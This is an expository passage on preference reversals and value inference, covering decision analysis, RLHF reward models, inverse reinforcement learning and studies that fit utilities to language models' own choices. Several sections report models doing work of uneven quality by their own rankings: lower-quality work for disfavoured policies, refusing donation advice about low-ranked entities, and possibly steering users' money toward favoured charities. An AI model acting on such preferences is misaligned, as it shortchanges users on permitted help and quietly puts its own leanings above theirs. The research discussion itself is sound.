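Kahneman conceded that in other problems people are dumbfounded and endorse neither answer. Sugden doubts that people often think in terms of a true self, and suspects that their view of it also depends on context. An analyst who relies on a client's revised answers should therefore check that they stay the same when the questions are asked in a different order. The analyst should also be wary of pressing the client, since some participants in the 1971 interviews changed their answers only after the experimenters pressed them hard.

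An analyst could instead choose the response that best fits the purpose of the analysis. Sugden (2005), in *Coping with Preference Anomalies in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, recommends that when hypothetical ways of paying give different valuations, economists should use the valuation from the way of paying most like a market. This rule does not require coherent preferences. It suits cost–benefit analysis because Sugden treats such analysis as a simulation of a market, but that is no reason to think the chosen valuation is closer to what people really want.

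If preferences are constructed, the analyst's proper job may be to help people construct them well. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommended breaking a complex value into its parts and working through the tradeoffs, so that the analyst helps build values rather than uncover existing ones. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw a danger in doctors playing the same role, because a doctor who explains the options also helps form the patient's preferences and must avoid dominating the patient.

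When a client cannot resolve a conflict, the analyst can do the calculation with both answers. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that report a preference only if it holds under every model consistent with what the person has said. For the client whose two utility curves value a 25% chance of $100 at $16 and $8, the analyst can recommend selling at $20 and refusing $5. At $12, selling is better under the $8 curve but worse under the $16 curve, and the analyst should tell the client so.

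## Learning human values from ratings and from comparisons

Developers of AI systems infer what people value from thousands of strangers' answers, so they usually can't go back to someone whose answers conflict, as a decision analyst can with a client. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators judge a language model's responses. The developers use these judgments to fit a reward model, which is a learned function that scores each response, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Annotators can compare two responses or rate one at a time, much as people in the earlier experiments chose between two bets or priced each one separately.

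### Fitting a reward model

For comparisons, developers mostly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, write the probability that someone prefers response y to response y′, given a request x, as

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

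Here r is the score. If two responses have equal scores, people should prefer each half the time. A response that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. The developer adjusts r until the annotators' actual choices are as probable as possible. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions, so comparisons can't show whether two responses are both good or both bad.

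Ratings do carry information about the level. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, rescaled ratings from 1 to 7 so that they ran from 0 to 1, then fitted a function f that made the average of

(σ(f(x, y)) − rating)²

as small as possible. This is ordinary regression with a curve that keeps predictions between 0 and 1.

Both methods need an assumption about how values produce answers. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each response has a score of its own and that people choose more consistently as the difference in scores grows. Regression assumes that annotators use the scale in the same way and that better responses get higher ratings on average. A developer who treats either fitted function as a measure of what people value also assumes procedure invariance.

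The software produces scores even when the assumption is false. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the usual fitting method then finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on which responses the developer paired.

### Two attributes and two reward models

Suppose that annotators care about only two attributes of a response, its accuracy and its detail, each on a scale from 0 to 10. They give accuracy more weight when comparing responses and detail more weight when rating them:

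- In comparisons, the score is 0.5 × accuracy + 0.2 × detail, and the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly.
- The average rating is 1 + 0.2 × accuracy + 0.4 × detail, which runs from 1 to 7.

Response X has an accuracy of 8 and a detail of 3. Response Y has an accuracy of 5 and a detail of 7.

| | Response X | Response Y | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score fitted to comparisons | 4.6 | 3.9 | People choose X 67% of the time |
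| Score fitted to ratings | 3.8 | 4.8 | People rate Y a point higher |

Each reward model perfectly predicts the kind of answer it was trained on but gets the order wrong for the other kind. More data of the same kind would not reveal this error, because the first model would also correctly predict new comparisons, and the second new ratings.

The two models agree when one response is better on both attributes. They disagree about some tradeoffs, because a point of accuracy is worth 2.5 points of detail in comparisons but only half a point in ratings. If X is 3 points more accurate and Y is between 1.5 and 7.5 points more detailed, the comparison model scores X higher and the rating model scores Y higher.

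### Ratings against comparisons in 2023

Bansal and colleagues tested whether real ratings and comparisons disagree in this way. They had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five responses to each of 5,200 instructions. They then selected 500 pairs of responses and recruited 26 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge them. Thirteen people rated the responses one at a time, and the other 13 compared them in pairs and could call a pair equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their answers for the analysis. GPT-3.5, another language model, did both tasks on a much larger scale.

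Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences, so a response rated 5 counted as preferred to one rated 4. They report that ratings and comparisons disagreed 58% of the time for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5. Their detailed results instead give 59.4% for people and 58% for GPT-3.5, and the individual entries add up to these figures. Both figures count a pair as a disagreement if it was a tie in one mode but not in the other.

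| Result | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both modes favored the same response | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both modes gave a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Only one mode gave a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The modes favored opposite responses | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Strict reversals therefore made up about 14% of the human results, or a third of the pairs in which both modes produced a winner. The ties are weaker evidence of inconsistency. Someone who slightly prefers one response may give both a 6, because a seven-point scale is too coarse to show small differences.

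Nobody did both tasks, so the human figures also mix differences between modes with differences between people. To measure ordinary disagreement, Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority view of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie. These agreed 62.7% of the time, and ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, agreed 63.1% of the time. Combined answers are less noisy than one person's, so if the mode made no difference, ratings and comparisons should perhaps have agreed more often than they did. Still, much of the 59% probably comes from ties and ordinary disagreement.

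Lichtenstein and Slovic had stronger evidence on this point, because the same people did both tasks and most reversals went in a predicted direction. Here the labels "response 1" and "response 2" were arbitrary, so there was no direction to predict. The ratings were also closer in reversals, as we would expect from noise. They differed by 1.28 points on average, compared with 1.58 in pairs where ratings and comparisons agreed on the winner.

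The annotators' explanations suggest that some people looked for different things when rating than when comparing. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". The first response asked which person was better at peeling oranges, and the second told a rambling story about sharing an orange. Neither followed the rules. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the story, and one of them called the first response "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated each response on its own checked it against the instructions, and gave the first a 4 and the story a 2.

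Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, because they had too little human data for training. Alpaca wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest. Human judges scored these picks against responses from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's usual win rate.

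| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparison | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each reward model did better when judged in the format it was trained on, though with human ratings the advantage was less than a point. The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge, and it held when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons and fitted both reward models with the same formula. In GPT-3.5's comparisons, the comparison-trained model then had a win rate of 47.3%, against 45% for the ratings-trained model. In its ratings, the comparison-trained model had 42% and the ratings-trained model 46%. The difference must therefore come from the answers, not from how the reward models were fitted.

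The models in this study are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the evaluation problem does not depend on those percentages. If annotators weight attributes as in the example of X and Y, a developer who trains and tests with comparisons will conclude that comparisons work better, and one who uses ratings for both will conclude that ratings do.

### The same annotator on different occasions

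A disagreement between modes means little if people also disagree with themselves within one mode. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested for this in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where people had given scores from 0 to 100. They compared the scores each person gave to very similar items and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. They found such gaps in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

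Some of the gaps were very large. One person saw the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests with nearly the same meaning, both asking for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistencies on identical material in PRISM. They attributed 25 to people having no preference and 14 to people constructing their answers on the spot, as Slovic described. Only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view, and the other four looked like mistakes in doing the task. The researchers made these judgments themselves, based largely on whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

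Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' inconsistency is more than random noise because it is related to how harmful they find the material. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But part of this relationship may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, however carelessly they answer. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce better reward models.

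### Changing the answers without changing the values

When a person's answers change, a researcher usually cannot tell whether the person's values have changed too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by assigning values to participants. Participants learned a delivery game on a grid, in which they lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. They then saw pairs of short path segments and said which they preferred.

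There are at least two sensible ways to answer. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the destination. On path A, it makes three moves, picks up a coin and ends up six moves away. On path B, it makes three moves straight towards the destination.

| | Points earned on the path | Best possible total from the start | Best possible total after this path | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −3 + 1 = −2 | 50 − 5 = 45 | −2 + 50 − 6 = 42 | 3 |
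| Path B | −3 | 45 | −3 + 50 − 2 = 45 | 0 |

Two people who want the same things can disagree about A and B. One prefers A because it has earned more points so far, while the other prefers B because its decisions have lower regret, meaning they reduce the best possible total by less. Most RLHF algorithms assume that people judge by points earned, although earlier research found that regret describes people's answers better.

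Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to push people towards one method or the other:

- They displayed each path's points or its regret on the screen, without telling people to use the numbers. This shifted preferences significantly towards whichever number people saw.
- They trained people to calculate one of the two numbers. This also worked for both.
- They changed only the question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted preferences significantly towards points earned, compared with "Which path do you prefer?". "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had a smaller effect in the intended direction, which was not significant.

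In most conditions, an algorithm that assumed people used a particular method learned a better reward function when the experimenters had steered people towards that method. Training people to count points was an exception. The groups were small, with 39 to 43 people each in the first experiment and 9 or 10 in the others.

This is direct evidence that the interface and the wording can change preferences while the underlying values stay fixed. It also suggests a different remedy, teaching people to answer the way the algorithm assumes. That is safe when the experimenters know the reward function because they made it up. With people's own values, training might change what they care about as well as how they express it, and experimenters couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the values had changed.

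### Differences that annotators miss

An even split between two responses might mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better in a way few people notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The Bradley-Terry formula treats both as a small difference in value. Xing replaces it with

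log odds of choosing y over y′ = default + attention × true difference in value

The default covers influences such as length, format and position on the screen. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing y to the chance of choosing y′. If 60% of people choose y, the log odds are about 0.4. That could mean a true difference of 0.4 with an attention of 1 and no default, or a difference of 4 with an attention of 0.1 and no default. It could also mean that y is worse by 1, with an attention of 0.1 and a default of 0.5 in its favor. More comparisons of the same pair cannot distinguish between these explanations.

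Uneven attention can also put the fitted scores in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. With attention levels that fit the example, 52.5% of people choose A over B, 52.5% choose A over C, and 62% choose B over C, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The majority chooses the better option in every pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts A about 0.27 above C and B about 0.33 above C. B gets the highest score because the formula can fit its large win over C only by raising B's score.

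Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the log odds around any loop of three or more models must sum to zero. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in log odds was inconsistent with any set of scores, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance (p = .008). The excess is small, and Xing notes that pooling votes from different people and prompts could also produce it. The result is evidence against a single score for each model, but much weaker evidence that attention is the cause.

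Annotators may also fail to notice when someone swaps the response they chose for the one they rejected. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI responses and explain some of their choices. On four of the 20 trials, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected. People noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One person chose a response that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then, after a swap, praised the rejected response for its "specific and accurate information".

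Wu concludes that context shapes the preferences developers collect. The experiment does not show that the choices were arbitrary, because each swap came after the person had chosen, and a normal project would already have recorded the original choice. People may have chosen for good reasons and then forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, and some explanations did refer to the response originally chosen. The finding is stronger evidence against using annotators' explanations to confirm their choices.

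In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in a large set of human comparisons before training reward models on them. In the smaller of two models, reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. The model's accuracy, meaning how often it picked the response people preferred, fell by less than a percentage point with 10% of the labels reversed and stayed above 61% with 30% reversed. A developer who checked only accuracy could miss the damage. Reversing the labels of the closest pairs did far more harm than reversing those of clear-cut pairs.

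### Why behavior alone does not reveal values

Developers could avoid questions altogether and try to infer a person's reward function from their behavior, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This approach usually assumes that people choose the best action, or choose better actions more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can be inferred without knowing how rational the person is.

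They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behavior by itself rules out no reward function at all. Suppose someone always takes a P bet over a $ bet. At least three accounts fit:

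| What the person wants | How they act on it |
|---|---|
| The P bet | They choose what they want |
| The $ bet | They choose the opposite of what they want |
| Neither more than the other | They choose the P bet whatever they want |

More observation does not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. This problem is more serious than the freedom to choose a zero and a unit for utility, which changes no ranking, because the possible reward functions here include exact opposites. Whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, its shortfall is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that it cannot rule out.

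When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. The three accounts above are all very simple by this measure, because each needs only a description of the behavior and a short instruction such as "the person wants to do exactly this". A realistic account, with separate values and biases, takes longer to describe, and an account with the opposite values and an opposite planner is about the same length. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the realistic account is short.

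People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when others have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about values and rationality, such as that nobody consistently pursues what they hate. An AI system would need similar assumptions, which it could not learn from observed behavior alone. The result therefore limits inference without assumptions, and ordinary assumptions rule out the strangest explanations of behavior.

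A preference reversal is harder to settle, because mistakes in pricing and in choosing are both ordinary, and either would be consistent with everything the person did.

### Treating each kind of feedback as a choice

Robots can learn from many kinds of human behavior besides comparisons. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed treating every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody listed them. The developer has to specify the options and which robot behavior each one stands for.

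| Feedback | What the person could have done | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Pick either of two behaviors | The behavior itself |
| Demonstration | Show any possible behavior | The behavior itself |
| Switching the robot off | Press the button or leave it | Stopping there, or finishing the current plan |
| Reward or punishment | Approve or disapprove | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

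If ψ(c) is the behavior that option c stands for, the probability of choosing c is

exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / the sum of exp(β·r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always choose the best option. With two options and β equal to 1, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

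A robot can combine different kinds of feedback because they all refer to the same reward function r. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. If a person compares two routes that both reach the destination, the robot can learn that the person wants it to avoid the rug, but not whether they want it to reach the destination. It can learn both from a demonstration, because the person could have shown a route that ended elsewhere.

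A robot can learn badly wrong values if its developer misjudges the options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who could not properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages. A robot that does not realize this will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the paper's worst case, the robot mistakes the best available feedback for the worst possible and learns the opposite of the true reward. Some mistakes about the options do less harm than others, so a developer who is unsure could err in the safer direction.

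Wrong assumptions about how people choose can also lead to errors in learning their values. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes simulations in which the harm from wrongly assuming the formula above was much greater than the differences caused by irrationality. One simulated person could see at most four steps ahead and walked towards a nearby reward, unaware of a much larger one further away. A robot that assumed the formula would infer that the nearby reward was nearly as good as the larger one, whereas a robot that knew how far the person could see could allow for it.

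No model of human choice is exact, so it matters how much a model's errors affect the inferred reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that very small biases, if deliberately designed to do so, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so better models should lead to more accurate rewards.

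### What a second response mode can add

Combining two kinds of feedback works best when each comes from a different question about the same values. In a lottery example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a person judging outcomes will prefer winning to losing, while a person judging decisions may prefer not to buy a ticket. An algorithm that accounts for which question each answer addresses learns more from both kinds of feedback than from either alone.

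The annotators who judged X and Y present a harder problem, because their choices and ratings imply different values. They choose X 67% of the time but rate Y higher on average. In Jeon and colleagues' formula, changing β makes answers more or less reliable, but as long as β is positive, the response with the higher reward is more likely to be chosen. If that response also tends to be rated higher, no single reward function can fit both the choices and the ratings, however noisy each is. A developer who fits one anyway will get a compromise that depends partly on how many answers of each kind they collected.

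The developer could let the weights differ between ratings and comparisons. The model would then predict both kinds of answer and show how far apart they are, but it would not identify the person's values. In the data, a point of accuracy is worth 2.5 points of detail in comparisons and 0.5 in ratings. The true exchange rate could be either of these, between them, or outside them. To choose one, the developer would have to assume something more, for example that comparisons are unbiased or that the two biases are equal and opposite.

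The developer can draw some conclusions without knowing the true rate exactly. If the developer assumes only that it lies between the two, a response that is 3 points more accurate is better if it is less than 1.5 points behind on detail, and worse if it is more than 7.5 points behind. Between those limits, a cautious system could ask a person instead of acting on a score.

Experiments with known values could narrow the range. A developer could teach people a scoring rule, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, then collect both ratings and comparisons and measure how far each departs from the rule. Using these measurements to correct real feedback would require assuming that people show the same biases when they judge by their own values, which the ratings and comparisons could not confirm.

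## Language models that choose, price and act

Researchers and developers also ask language models to choose and to name prices, for two purposes. The first is to have the model stand in for a user. A travel assistant might read that someone cares more about a short trip than a low fare, then estimate what that person would pay for each flight. The second is to measure the model's own preferences. Researchers ask which outcomes it prefers and fit utilities to its answers. Both uses raise the question Lichtenstein and Slovic raised about people, which is whether numbers inferred from one kind of response, such as choices, predict another, such as prices.

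### Two questions about the same flights

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether a model's answers about a user could all come from one utility function. Each prompt included a short description of the user's priorities and one of two questions:

- What is the most the user would pay for this item?
- Here are two items with listed prices. How much would the second price have to change for the user to find the two offers equally good? A positive answer means that the second item could cost more, and a negative answer means that it must become cheaper.

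Ford and colleagues assume that an item x offered at price p is worth U(x) − p to the user, where U(x) is the item's value in dollars. The first question should then yield U(x). If the second offer is item y at price q, the second question should yield

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Suppose a slow flight costs $220 and a fast one $360. When the model evaluates each flight alone, it estimates that the user would pay at most $300 for the slow one and $420 for the fast one. By these estimates, the slow flight would leave the user $80 better off and the fast one $60, so the fast flight would have to be $20 cheaper to be equally good. But when the model compares the two offers directly, it estimates that the fast flight could cost $40 more than it does and still be as good as the slow one. The two methods therefore put the fast flight's break-even price $60 apart, and an assistant would book the slow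 flight if it used the first method and the fast one if it used the second.

No pair of values fits all three answers. The closest are $280 for the slow flight and $440 for the fast one, which are off by $20 on each answer. Ford and colleagues measured inconsistency as the average error that remained after they gave every item its best-fitting value. They also compared the two estimates directly for 48 pairs of offers per model.

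They put every question to each model 15 times and averaged the answers to reduce random variation. In the table, the first three columns of figures give the average error as a percentage of the listed prices. The last two count the pairs in which the two estimates differed significantly and the pairs in which they clearly favored opposite offers.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Estimates differed (of 48) | Opposite offers (of 48) |
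|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

The consistency test covered nine combinations, with three user descriptions for each of three types of item. Five models failed in all nine, and Qwen failed in four. Qwen's deviations from consistency were no smaller than the other models', so it probably failed less often because its repeated answers varied more, which makes a real inconsistency harder to confirm.

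The hotel figures look much worse than the flight figures, but the two are not directly comparable. The hotel fit had only three adjustable room values to match 23 answers, while the flight fit had 19 adjustable values to match 38. The hotel offers were also odder, and included a half-star room at $1,000 a night.

Adding up small comparisons also caused errors. Ford and colleagues took four changes in a single feature, such as travel time, and divided each into smaller steps. For every model, adding up the answers for 16 steps gave a total further from the direct answer, on average, than adding up the answers for two. With GPT-OSS, the average gap grew from 8% to 36% of the listed prices.

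### What the linear value of money adds

The test can compare the two questions only because it assumes that utility is linear in money, meaning that a dollar matters equally to the user however much they have already spent. Without this assumption, some mismatches would be legitimate, as they were between people's buying bids and choices.

Suppose a traveler has only $500 to spend. They value a plain room at $450 and would pay $800 for a better one if they had the money. They would therefore pay at most $450 for the plain room and $500 for the better one, a difference of $50. But if both rooms are listed at $100, they would pay up to $350 more for the better one, because the $450 total is within their budget. Both answers are correct, but the test would record a $300 mismatch.

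Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out budgets and wealth effects. One of their three apartment descriptions mentions "a reasonable rental budget", and it produced the largest misses of the three in five of the six models. But budgets are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the flight description that put a short trip first mentions no budget and still produced the largest misses of the three flight descriptions in four models.

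Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between hotel rooms on a user's behalf in 240 pairs, rather than asking them for dollar amounts. They then inferred from the choices how much extra the models would pay for features such as a harbor view. The larger models' choices yielded interpretable values, generally higher than those from a study of human guests. Describing the user as a business traveler raised the values, and describing the user as a student on a budget lowered them. Some smaller models kept picking whichever room came first, or seemed to prefer higher prices.

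Ford and colleagues did not compare dollar answers with choices, so their test is not a direct counterpart of the reversals found in people in 1971. The test also cannot show which answer is closer to what a user wants, because no real users took part. The descriptions were only a sentence or two long and did not specify most of the user's values.

### Utilities for the model's own choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured a model's own preferences in *Utility Engineering* by asking which of two possible states of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

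They then gave each outcome a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. This resembles the formula that developers fit to human comparisons of responses, except that each outcome has its own amount of noise.

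Mazeika and colleagues fitted these utilities for 23 models and 500 outcomes. Larger models had more consistent preferences, and the largest had cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the prizes. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

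Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that models rely more on their utilities to guide decisions as they get larger.

### Offering a preferred outcome

If a model's utilities function like a person's desires, the model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to the models' choices among policies and among different numbers of lives saved, where the lives varied by nationality, religion or animal species. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

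The models then entered imaginary competitions. They wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. According to each prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In one example from *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, a winning essay on bike lanes would save 60 giant pandas.

Zhou and Ackerman compared pairs of entries for the same task. For one entry, the outcome promised in the prompt came from the top third of that model's ranking, and for the other it came from the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcomes. Other comparisons varied a different part of the prompt. The table leaves out ties.

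| First prompt | Second prompt | First entry judged better | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct request for effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

High-ranked outcomes did not reliably improve any model's work on any task. A direct request for effort did so in 25 of the 28 model-task combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not change the result for high-ranked outcomes.

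An expected-utility maximizer might also have produced equally good work for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. If effort doesn't lower its utility, it should do its best for any outcome it prefers to nothing, which can include low-ranked outcomes because the fitted scale has no natural zero. But it should then do better work when offered a good outcome than when offered nothing. Zhou and Ackerman found no such improvement, even when the promised outcome was saving 1,000 human lives.

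The post mentions one exception, where entries for high-ranked outcomes won significantly more often when the difference in utility was largest. This came entirely from the policy outcomes, and seems to be because the models did worse work for policies they ranked very low.

### Whether the utilities are empty

The utilities predict new choices and some other behavior. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five models choose between pairs drawn from 72 entities, then asked the same models which of two entities a user should donate to. The two rankings correlated at .94 to .98. This is only modest evidence that the preferences influence behavior more widely, because picking a charity for someone else is so similar to picking a favorite.

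Models refused more often to give donation advice about entities they had ranked low, with correlations of .57 to .83. But when correct answers on a reading test would earn money for an entity, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one was less accurate for them, and two showed no relationship. On more complex tasks, preferences had no detectable effect. Both studies therefore suggest that these preferences affect a model's advice more than the quality of its work.

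A preference can also be real without acting as an incentive. A translator may care much more about one client's cause than another's and still translate for both with equal care. Zhou and Ackerman did not test people, so there is no human baseline for how much an essay on bike lanes should improve when pandas are at stake.

The prompt may also have weakened the incentive. It included the instruction to "focus solely on the essay topic", which a model trained to follow instructions might take as a reason to disregard the sponsor. Some readers of the post suspected that the models knew the scenario was fake, but according to the post, harmful outcomes changed the work in the same kind of prompt, and the models' written reasoning seldom showed suspicion.

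Zhou and Ackerman did not fit utilities to the harmful outcomes, which they chose because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. If the models would rank these outcomes far below all the others, very low utilities may affect the quality of the models' work even though high ones do not. Or the training may have lowered the quality directly rather than through utility.

The experiment is good evidence that these utilities did not act as incentives, and that an accurate fit to forced choices doesn't show that a model will work towards what it chooses. It does not show that the utilities are meaningless. The post goes further and suggests that preferences that look misaligned are probably not a safety concern. The donation advice is a reason to doubt this, since a model that consistently recommends the charities it ranks highly could redirect users' money without working harder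 for those charities.

### Strategic games and choice tests

Writing an essay is very different from choosing between A and B, so some mismatch is unsurprising. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared two settings in which models only make choices. The first was 15 tests, mostly adapted from economics and psychology, such as dividing money between oneself and someone else. The second was three games with a partner who followed a disclosed rule. Players contributed to a shared fund, contributed to prevent a possible loss, or drew on a resource that could run out.

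Abels and colleagues described preferences in both settings with the same function. Leaving out a constant that only sets the scale, it is

U = m·[(1 − a)·X + a·Y] − q·|X − Y| + e·E

X is the model's payoff, Y is the partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e measure concern for money, inequality and the environment, and a is the partner's share of the concern for money. The analysis also allowed for random choices and, in the games, for short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating moves, so that these would not be mistaken for preferences.

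They tested three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Without instructions about what to value, the models appeared to care about different things in the two settings:

| Weight | Choice tests | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the concern for money (a) | About one half | Close to zero |
| Environment (e) | High | Lower in every game, and close to zero in the resource game |
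| Inequality (q) | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The tests and games therefore give consistent results for inequality but not for the partner or the environment. Suppose each token a player contributes in the shared-fund game returns 0.6 tokens to that player and gives the partner 0.8. If we ignore inequality and the environment, a player who weights both payoffs equally gains 0.5 × (0.6 − 1) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 from each token and should contribute them all, while a player who cares only about their own payoff loses 0.4 and should contribute nothing.

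The models' choices confirmed that the difference matters. In the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for, all three models earned more for themselves in every game than their test answers predicted.

The games were more consistent with one another. Abels and colleagues gave the models 24 sets of instructions about what to value, and the weights inferred from one game generally matched those inferred from another about as closely as the instructions did. But each game had only one description, so the models may have been responding to its wording as well as the payoffs. The analysis also cannot fully separate preferences from habits of choice.

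Instructions did not remove the difference between settings. When the models were told to care only about the environment, their average environmental weight was .95 in the choice tests, .99 in the game about preventing a loss and .88 in the shared-fund game, but only .42 in the resource game. A developer who relied on the choice tests would have expected the models to protect the resource much more than they did.
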